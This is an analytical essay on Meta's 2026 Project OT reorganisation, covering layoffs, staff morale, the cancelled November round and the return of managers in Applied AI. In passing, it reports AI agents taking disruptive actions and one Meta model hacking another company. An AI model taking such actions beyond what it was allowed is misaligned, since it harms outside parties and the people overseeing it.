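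A preference for money may also predate Project OT. The union organiser in London told Bansal that, until recently, most colleagues had felt "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it." In the organiser's view, the tracking and the lack of respect made them reconsider. Orosz's description of Meta's performance reviews before AI agents, with managers fighting over their teams' pay and engineers pushing up every number that might count, also suggests that pay was already a strong motive. But employees who only wanted to earn as much as possible before leaving would have little reason to build a union, unless they expected it to raise their pay quickly.

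An increase in resignations around the turn of the year could come from a fall in pay, even if the culture has not changed. Meta's shares cost around $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, and about $540 when Orosz wrote in August 2026. Suppose an engineer had received 2,000 shares at $200, vesting over four years. The 500 shares that vest each year were meant to be worth $100,000 but are worth $270,000 at the higher price. When the original grant runs out, a new grant of $100,000 a year leaves the engineer $170,000 a year worse off. Orosz reports that some employees expect more resignations when this happens.

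Tech jobs outside Meta had become harder to find. According to Bansal, more than 150,000 tech workers lost their jobs in the first half of 2026, and a Google engineer told her that people like him no longer had several alternatives. Orosz thinks Meta's engineers are in great demand, though he is not neutral, since he urges other companies to recruit them. Both views may be right for different people. An expert in AI infrastructure can have several offers when a mid-level engineer has none. In that case few people would leave Meta overall, but many of those it most needs would, as Orosz predicts.

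The evidence supports the claim that Meta lost valuable engineers because of the layoffs and transfers, but gives much weaker support to the claim that those who stayed have become mercenaries.

### Meta's attempts to raise morale

In a memo after the May layoffs, Zuckerberg told the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Employees noticed that he had not ruled out cuts in individual teams or a new round in January. The AI infrastructure engineer expected another round in early 2027.

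In Britain, Meta withdrew some of the layoffs. Employers there must consult staff before a mass layoff, and when the consultation ended, several infrastructure and security teams learned that they would lose no engineers. By then, some of the people at risk had started looking for other jobs.

After his remarks on morale, Bosworth admitted in a memo that the leadership had done an "atrocious job explaining the vision" behind the restructuring, according to CXM's *Meta's Employee Morale Crisis*. But many employees had understood the vision and objected to it. Meta also responded to employees' complaints. Bosworth said the company would limit managers to about 20 direct reports, move people between teams less often and offer optional AI coaching. Maher Saba, the head of Applied AI, let people whom Meta had forced into the division apply for jobs elsewhere, IBTimes UK reports.

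The limit of 20 people per unit head was a clear retreat from the plan for each to oversee 30 to 50. It would halve the time that the head of a 40-person unit needs for individual meetings. Meta also increased its budgets for travel, team events and office snacks, but these don't improve job security.

Bosworth undid some of this goodwill in July. At a question-and-answer session, an employee asked whether AI productivity gains could allow Meta to bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled programme that had given staff a few extra days off. Bosworth replied, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb," according to The Next Web's *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (2026). He hoped people would use the extra time to do "even more and cooler stuff" for users. According to TechRadar's *Meta Chief Technology Officer Andrew Bosworth says AI productivity gains should now*,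 he also told the employee to ask their parents what they thought of requesting days off as a "career strategy". Some later accounts date the exchange to August, when the press reported it.

Bosworth later apologised for coming down "too hard" and acknowledged that the question might have been a joke. Meta already gave employees four weeks of holiday, public holidays and two "choice days", so the refusal was not harsh in itself. But three extra days are only a little over 1% of a working year, and Bosworth's own figures showed 36% more changes reaching users. Meta could have shared a small part of that gain with its employees, many of whom believed that AI would bring them only layoffs.

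No Pulse results from after these measures seem to be public. If Meta keeps to its half-yearly schedule, the next survey should take place by the end of February 2027, by which time Zuckerberg's assurance about layoffs "this year" will have expired.

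## Why the November round was cancelled

Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round on the night of 19 May, which allowed him to tell staff the next day that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. Reuters learned of the decision from one internal document but could not establish the reason for it. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what Meta's leaders knew at the time and what they did afterwards.

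### The night of 19 May

By that evening it was very late to stop the May round. Meta had announced it almost four weeks earlier, and the first notices were due early the next morning. *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (Paul, 2026) reported that some of the 7,000 transfers had already happened. The November round was still more than five months away, and Meta had never told staff a date for it, so Zuckerberg could cancel it without undoing anything.

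He probably still thought the first round of layoffs was worthwhile and had doubts only about the second. He could have postponed the May notices too, though it would have been somewhat embarrassing, but he let Meta lay off about 8,000 people.

The Next Web reports that Meta told Reuters its leaders cancelled the second round before working out how many people would lose their jobs. The number of jobs saved is therefore unknown. The plan may still have been serious, because Meta had not settled the size of the May round either when Reuters first reported on it, 68 days before the layoffs, and that round took place on schedule.

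### What Zuckerberg told staff in May, June and July

In his 20 May memo, Zuckerberg wrote that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and admitted that leadership had not communicated as clearly as it wanted to. According to Paul, employees quoted the words "company-wide" and "expect" in the comments, and one wrote, "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly'." Meta had never confirmed Reuters' April report of further cuts, so employees couldn't tell from the memo alone whether Zuckerberg had dropped a real plan.

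Three weeks later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a memo that Sinkewicz reported on 12 June in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (2026), he acknowledged errors in the overhaul. According to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026), he promised more stability but added, "I don't want to over promise", and predicted that Meta would "almost certainly make more" mistakes. The IANS headline is stronger than anything the article quotes him as saying.

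The remedies in the June memo suggest that the mistakes Zuckerberg meant were in how Meta had treated its staff. He wanted to find new roles for the people Meta had assigned to train AI models, reduce the number of employees per manager, and hold a large hackathon in July to get teams working together. None of the quoted passages concerns whether the agents could do the work.

At a staff meeting at the start of July, Mark Zuckerberg said the agents' development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" and Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", in remarks that Marneedi quotes from Reuters. He also said that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it should have been and that executives had misjudged its timing. He expected meaningful benefits within three to six months, according to The News International's *Meta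 CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026).

Agents could have improved every month and still disappointed someone who expected the improvement to speed up. The four months he described began in early March, so about two and a half had passed by 19 May. But he was speaking in hindsight and may not have seen the trend that early.

Bosworth told the same meeting that a review had found no case of activity-tracking data being used to train AI. If so, the programme had angered employees for months without improving the agents.

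### What Meta's leaders could have known

Some of the best-known evidence about Project OT dates from after the decision.

| Evidence | Date in 2026 | Could it have influenced the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability warnings from infrastructure teams | March | Yes |
| Internal post about disruptive actions by agents | April | Yes |
| Higher forecast for capital expenditure | April | Yes |
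| Flyers and petition against the activity tracking | By 12 May | Yes |
| Gale's announcement of 7,000 transfers | 18 May | Yes |
| Meta's discovery of the Instagram takeovers | 31 May | No |
| Bosworth's post on code changes and features | Early June | Not the post itself, but perhaps the data behind it |
| Zuckerberg's remarks on the agents' slow progress | Early July | Only if he had already noticed the trend |
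| Fall in Meta's shares after its second-quarter results | After 29 July | No |
| Pulse survey with 55% favourable sentiment | Unknown; Reuters reported it in August | Unclear |

### The staff revolt

Reuters describes employees as being "in open revolt" by 19 May, and the timing of the petition supports this. According to Financial News (2026), more than 1,500 people had signed it within days of the layoffs, about five in six of everyone who eventually signed. The article also cites an analysis of Blind, a forum where employees post anonymously, that found morale at Meta at an all-time low. Angry people may post there more than contented ones, but that was presumably true in earlier years too.

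The revolt also explains why Zuckerberg decided that night. He could have waited until September to decide on the November layoffs, which would have given him almost four more months of data on the agents and on how the smaller teams were coping. But on 20 May he had to write to the roughly 70,000 people who were staying, many of whom would want to know whether they were next. He could not honestly tell them that he expected no more company-wide layoffs while his executives were planning some. And after two leaks in two months, he had to assume that a false promise would be exposed.

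Zuckerberg made few other concessions at the time, which is a reason to doubt that he cancelled the round mainly to calm the staff. The tracking software had no pause button until June, and Meta was still notifying people of transfers on 20 May. Letting employees switch off the software would have been a smaller concession than giving up a round of layoffs, so he could have started with that.

Anxiety alone probably didn't cost Meta enough to outweigh the savings, either. At the $300,000 per employee assumed earlier, a second round of 8,000 layoffs would have saved $2.4 billion a year. Lost work between May and November would have cost that much only if each of the 70,000 employees had wasted about a quarter of their working time. Resignations are a more plausible worry. Losing the only person who understands an important system can cost far more than that person's salary, and that summer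 Meta was offering some engineers more than $1 million in shares to stay.

### The disappointing agents

Engadget suggests that the agents' poor results were one reason for the reversal, citing Bosworth's figures and Zuckerberg's remarks in July. Both came after 19 May, but the underlying data may already have been available. Bosworth posted his year-on-year comparison only about two weeks later, so he could have seen much the same trend in May. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* also states that there were already signs in internal data by then that the agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for.

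Bosworth's figures would have been a good reason to cancel the November round. Even if the agents caused the whole rise in features, a team could lose only about 26% of its people before it shipped fewer features than it had a year earlier. The May layoffs and transfers had already taken about 19% of the average team, so Meta could have removed only another 9% of those who remained. The human-resources executive's projection implied that the November round would cut about one in six.

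The warnings from March and April are weaker evidence because they concerned faults and damage, not how much work the agents got done. A planner could have taken them seriously and still believed that the agents would be safe enough by November. But Reuters' sources said in April that executives might adjust the later cuts as AI developed, so the leaders had at least considered changing the plan in response to AI's progress.

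The agents' weakness doesn't explain well why Zuckerberg cancelled the round instead of postponing the decision. In July, he still expected benefits between early October and early January, the period that included the November round. If he was as optimistic in May, he could have kept planning and made the layoffs depend on the agents' results in the autumn. But he may have been less confident in private than he sounded in front of his staff.

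### Investors and the cost of AI

Some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its AI spending, according to Reuters. The company planned to invest at least $130 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Analysts expected this spending to use up the cash from its operations that year, Politis writes, citing estimates from the data company LSEG.

But investors' doubts about spending would normally be a reason to lay off more people, since the layoffs were partly meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure. The savings from another 8,000 layoffs would also have covered less than 2% of the $130 billion.

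Investors could have influenced the decision indirectly if they feared that the upheaval would harm the apps whose revenue pays for the data centres. No known evidence shows that they raised this with Zuckerberg before 19 May. He also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so unhappy investors can sell their shares but can't overrule him. Orosz argues that Meta, with record revenue and profits, was under no pressure to change radically.

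Investors showed their unease more clearly in late July, when Meta's shares fell after its second-quarter results. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts raised their estimates of Meta's 2026 expenses by 2.5% but of its revenue by only 0.3%, and lowered their profit forecasts. Meta had cancelled the November round more than two months before these results.

### The transfers

Meta may no longer have needed a second round because it had already moved so many people. The company described the transfers to Reuters as the outcome of its planning exercise. Meta wanted smaller teams and more people to produce training data, and the transfers achieved both by moving several thousand people to that work.

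The transfers can explain the cancellation only if they grew much larger than executives had expected, and it isn't known whether they did. Gale announced them the day before Zuckerberg's decision, but executives had known about them for much longer. Saba was telling engineers by 9 April that they had to move, and on 17 April Reuters' sources still expected a second round of layoffs. Meta therefore pursued both plans at once for more than a month.

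Transfers also did not cut costs, which was one of the aims Meta gave for Project OT. The teams had not shrunk by anywhere near the 60% in the most drastic scenarios.

This explanation would suit Meta because it makes the cancellation look like the early success of a plan, but the company does not seem to have given it as Zuckerberg's reason.

### The most likely combination

The staff revolt best explains why Zuckerberg acted that night, as he wanted to reassure the people who were staying. The agents and the transfers help explain why he was willing to give up the round. Many teams had already shrunk, and the agents were unlikely to be ready to make up for another large cut. The savings he would lose were also small next to the AI budget. Investors' doubts add little to this explanation.

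Alternatively, Zuckerberg may have lost confidence in the agents, and reassuring the staff was merely a welcome side effect. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing what he was reading and discussing that week. Doubts about the agents probably mattered more if his executives had just shown him figures like Bosworth's, and the revolt probably mattered more if they were mostly discussing what to write to the remaining employees.

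Orosz also suggests that huge layoffs that Meta attributed to AI could have led governments to tax AI companies more heavily or give employees stronger protection. He doesn't offer this as an explanation for the cancellation, because Meta's leaders don't seem to have considered it, which surprises him.

### What remained of Project OT

The reorganisation continued after Zuckerberg cancelled the November round of layoffs. At least 11 units had pods in June, after the decision, and Engadget wrote in late August that parts of Meta were still using smaller, AI-assisted teams. Applied AI also continued, though with fewer of the engineers Meta had drafted into it. Meta did stop the activity tracking, but the reason was the data leak in June.

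Meta raised its minimum forecast for AI spending in 2026 to $130 billion, from $125 billion in April.

Meta could also keep shrinking without another company-wide layoff. If 8% of its roughly 67,500 remaining employees left in a year and it replaced only half of them, it would have 2,700 fewer people. Closing open positions and pushing out poor performers, both part of the original plan, would have a similar effect.

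### "Betting on people"

In public, Meta began to present AI as a way to give workers more power. It ran an advertisement saying it was "betting on people", and in August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay titled "The Future Is For Everyone". *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'* (Fore, 2026) reports that he predicted new careers such as "world builders" and "personal biologists".

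Zuckerberg bases his optimism partly on the claim that "invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). He treats the two as competing for limited computing power, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. A company that uses its chips to automate existing jobs has fewer left for inventing things that might create new jobs. Companies may still choose automation, because automating an existing job saves a known salary, while an invention may earn nothing.

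Zuckerberg also allows in the essay that "company sizes may shrink", as they did when technology companies took over from industrial giants. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* explains that he expects more companies with fewer people in each. If the average company shrank by 60%, it would take 2.5 times as many companies to employ the same number of people. That could happen over several decades, but it would be little help to someone who loses a job at Meta before the new companies exist.

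This part of the essay is compatible with Project OT, and nothing in the known passages suggests that Zuckerberg had changed his mind about small teams. The essay's first readers couldn't connect it to the plan because Reuters didn't disclose the plan until about two weeks later.

However, the essay was not mainly a reply to angry employees. Chan and Ortutay report that in it Zuckerberg calls the concentration of AI the biggest risk, and that he published it days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* argues that the future Zuckerberg describes would mainly benefit Meta.

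### The pledge, the July forecast and 2027

Zuckerberg's pledge covers only 2026, and layoffs in a single division, like those Meta made earlier in the year, would not break it. Accounts of Reuters' investigation from late August mention no further company-wide round, though the pledge still had four months left.

The July forecast is harder to judge, because "meaningful benefits" from AI could mean better advertising as well as more productive engineers. If advertising counts, Zuckerberg can point to Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, about 2% more than the $63.2 billion analysts expected in early August, according to S&P Global. But he made the forecast while explaining why the reorganisation had not yet produced results, so employees probably thought he meant benefits from the agents.

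There is much less evidence about the agents, because Zuckerberg gave no count of features with the third-quarter results. Reuters found the comparison between features and code in an internal post. Meta never published it, although The Next Web calls it the number that Meta "stopped publishing". An updated comparison would show whether the stronger models Meta released in the autumn had narrowed the gap.

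The six months in Zuckerberg's forecast end in early January 2027, within days of the pledge's end. Reuters could not determine in August what Meta planned to do next, and neither the May memo nor the June memo is known to contain a promise about 2027. The case for smaller teams will be stronger than in May if the agents improve as he expected. Even if they don't, Meta will still have to pay for its data centres, and its free cash flow was already negative in the third quarter.

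## Managers asked to return in September 2026

While the rest of the reorganisation continued, Meta began asking some individual contributors in Applied AI, the division that produces training data for its models, whether they would like to manage teams again. Business Insider reported this in September 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to Tronco.

The request covered one division, and people could say no. There seems to be no public figure for how many people Meta asked or how many agreed. dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) says only "some". Some of the employees Meta moved into Applied AI in the spring had been managers. Meta was presumably asking them in particular, since both accounts describe a return to management. Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

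Meta's request for a few engineers to lead teams attracted attention because the company had twice set out to have fewer managers, in 2023 and 2026. The same request would be routine at most companies.

### The 2023 "flattening"

In February 2023 Meta told many managers and directors to take non-managing jobs or leave. *Meta is 'flattening' its workforce* (Frier and Wagner, 2023) reported that employees called this a "flattening". Senior managers were to pass the instruction down over several weeks, separately from the performance reviews then under way, and Meta would make the cuts gradually, person by person. Meta had laid off 13% of its staff three months earlier, but Zuckerberg still found the company slow and bloated. Some employees agreed, because some managers oversaw only one or two people and some teams were competing to reach similar goals.

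Removing managers like these does little harm. Suppose 12 managers have two reports each. If three stay on as managers and the other nine go back to engineering, each of the three has 11 reports, and Meta gains nine engineers without hiring anyone. Eleven is fairly ordinary, since the average American manager had 12.1 reports in 2025, according to a Gallup survey cited in *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). Very large teams pull that average up, so a typical manager probably has fewer.

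Fortune (2024) reports that Zuckerberg later made the flatter structure permanent because he had seen employees "execute better and faster", and Meta then turned to its vice presidents. His impression is hard to check because Meta was also cutting thousands of jobs and weak projects around the same time.

Even if he was right about 2023, that didn't necessarily mean Meta could go much further. The memo that founded Applied AI in March 2026 set out a plan for 50 people per manager, twice what Zillman describes as the usual maximum. The May layoffs then fell disproportionately on managers, and some of those who kept their jobs had to stop managing. One engineering manager called the change "suboptimal" on LinkedIn and began looking at other opportunities, according to People Matters' *After layoffs, Meta turns managers into individual contributor roles amid AI restructuring*.

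### What pods and AI would have had to take over

Managers decide which problems a team works on first. An AI agent can count how many people give up on a sign-up form and how many complain about slow videos, but someone still has to decide which problem matters more to Meta and answer for that choice. A pod lead could do this for a single pod.

Disputes between teams are harder to delegate. If two pods need the same database specialist in the same month, their leads can try to agree, but neither has formal authority over the other, so the head of the unit has to decide if they can't. A head with 48 people in 12 pods has 66 pairs of pods that might come into conflict.

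Managers also judge performance, and at Meta they argue with other managers over a fixed quota for each rating, according to Orosz. An engineer is at a disadvantage if their manager barely knows their work. In 2024, the executives who rated Meta's vice presidents had to label 10% to 12.5% of them as underperforming, according to Fortune. If the same share applied to engineers, a manager with eight reports would have to give that label to about one person, whom they would know well. A manager with 50 would have to give it to five or six, and might rely on numbers that are easy to inflate, such as each person's count of code changes.

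Managers also help people develop. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he had no regular one-to-one meetings with the people who report to him, because they should be able to manage themselves. But he said that for the rest of the company, management was "an important way that people grow" (Fortune, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *The megamanager era* that coaching suffers first when a manager has too many reports, particularly for people early in their careers. A junior engineer also needs someone to speak up for them in meetings they don't attend. And with fewer management jobs, an engineer who wants to lead people has fewer chances of promotion.

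AI can already do some of a manager's work, such as scheduling, drafting messages and summarising what a team has done. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher whom Lichtenberg interviewed, thinks automation is good for workers when it removes the parts of a job that need little expertise and leaves more time for the rest. For managers, that would mean less paperwork and more coaching. They lose this benefit if their company uses the time saved to give them more people to manage.

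### Eight reports and fifty

Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends half of that on planning, hiring and meetings with other teams, which leaves 20 hours for the people who report to them. The table shows how far those 20 hours go in a normal week and in a week when two people have serious problems and need five hours each. The last column assumes that a careful half-yearly review takes three hours per person.

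| Direct reports | Time per person, normal week | Time for each of the others when two people need five hours | Total time for half-yearly reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 24 hours |
| 20 | 1 hour | 33 minutes | 60 hours |
| 50 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 150 hours |

With eight reports, a manager can talk to each person every week, read some of their work and help when they get stuck. With 50, the manager has time for one short conversation with each, and the reviews alone would take almost four full working weeks, twice a year.

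Better AI tools can't close this gap just by doing the paperwork. Even if they freed the manager to spend all 40 hours on people, each of the 50 would get 48 minutes, about a third of what each of the eight gets now. A more realistic saving of 10 hours a week would let a manager give 12 people as much time each as the eight get now. For one manager to handle 50 people, AI would also have to do some of the coaching and judging, or people would have to need much less of it.

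André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that AI might take over some of the work of allocating tasks and counselling employees. But he expected Meta's experiment to "end in tragedy". In his view, managers with so many reports burn out, less experienced employees get overlooked, and the loudest people and the problem cases take up most of the attention, while the rest lack direction. He says research puts the right number of reports per manager at seven, give or take a few.

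Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had about 60 direct reports in 2025 and avoided regular one-to-one meetings. But people who report to a chief executive are usually senior leaders, and many can delegate to their own staff. A better argument for Meta's ratio is that Spicer himself thinks flat structures work best among experts such as software engineers, who coordinate with one another and share professional standards. Applied AI had many experienced engineers, and writing separate training problems takes less coordination than changing a shared app.

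On the other hand, many of them were new to this kind of work and hadn't chosen it, so they probably needed more of a manager's time than they had in their old teams.

### Did the flat structure fail?

The request looks like an admission that Spicer was right, which would fit what happened at other companies. The online shoe shop Zappos abolished managers and job titles in 2015 and eventually brought managers back. Spicer says companies removed many middle managers when offices got computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but the number grew again as the companies became more complex. These cases are not very close to Applied AI, which always had some managers, but they suggest that managerial work tends to come back.

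A more ordinary explanation is that Meta had created a very large division in a hurry and was still organising it. Applied AI had about 2,000 people on 20 May and about 6,500 in June. At 50 people per manager, that growth alone would have raised the number of managers needed from 40 to 130. Some of the most obvious candidates for these jobs already worked there as individual contributors.

However, Meta had given up on the ratio of 50 reports per manager by June, when it was proposing a limit of about 20, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. A division of 6,500 would need 325 managers under that limit, 195 more than at the old ratio. Meta would have had no reason to lower the number if it were simply filling the posts in its original plan.

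The timing also makes growth a weaker explanation. Most of the new people had arrived by June, and Meta then let some of them leave the division. One essay predicted that Applied AI would shrink to 4,600 people by the end of 2026. Even at that size, it would need 230 managers under the new limit, 100 more than the 130 required for 6,500 people at the old ratio. So the September request may be mostly a late consequence of the June decision. This assumes that the division had about 50 people per manager, as the founding memo planned. If managers there managed far fewer people, Meta may only have been replacing managers who had left.

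Meta may also have wanted to keep its former managers. One who dislikes being an individual contributor is likely to look for another job, as the one on LinkedIn did, and offering them a team costs much less than the share grants Meta was giving some engineers that summer. This would explain why the move was voluntary. The anger over the compulsory transfers in April would also explain it, since it gave Meta a good reason not to order anyone into a new role again.

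Meta backed away from the extreme ratio planned for Applied AI within about three months, but that doesn't show that flat structures failed at the company. The limit of 20 is still far above the American average and almost three times Spicer's seven. The request also concerned only Applied AI, so we can infer little from it about the pods in Meta's product teams. Tronco fairly calls the request a partial reversal, but a voluntary request in one division doesn't support the headline's claim that Zuckerberg is "quietly rebuilding" Meta's management ranks.

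The number of managers in Applied AI would be a better measure of the change than the request. If the division still has about 6,500 people, around 130 managers would mean that Meta has only filled the posts in its original plan, and around 325 would mean that it has applied the June limit. Having 800 or more managers would bring the division close to the conventional structure that Project OT was supposed to replace.
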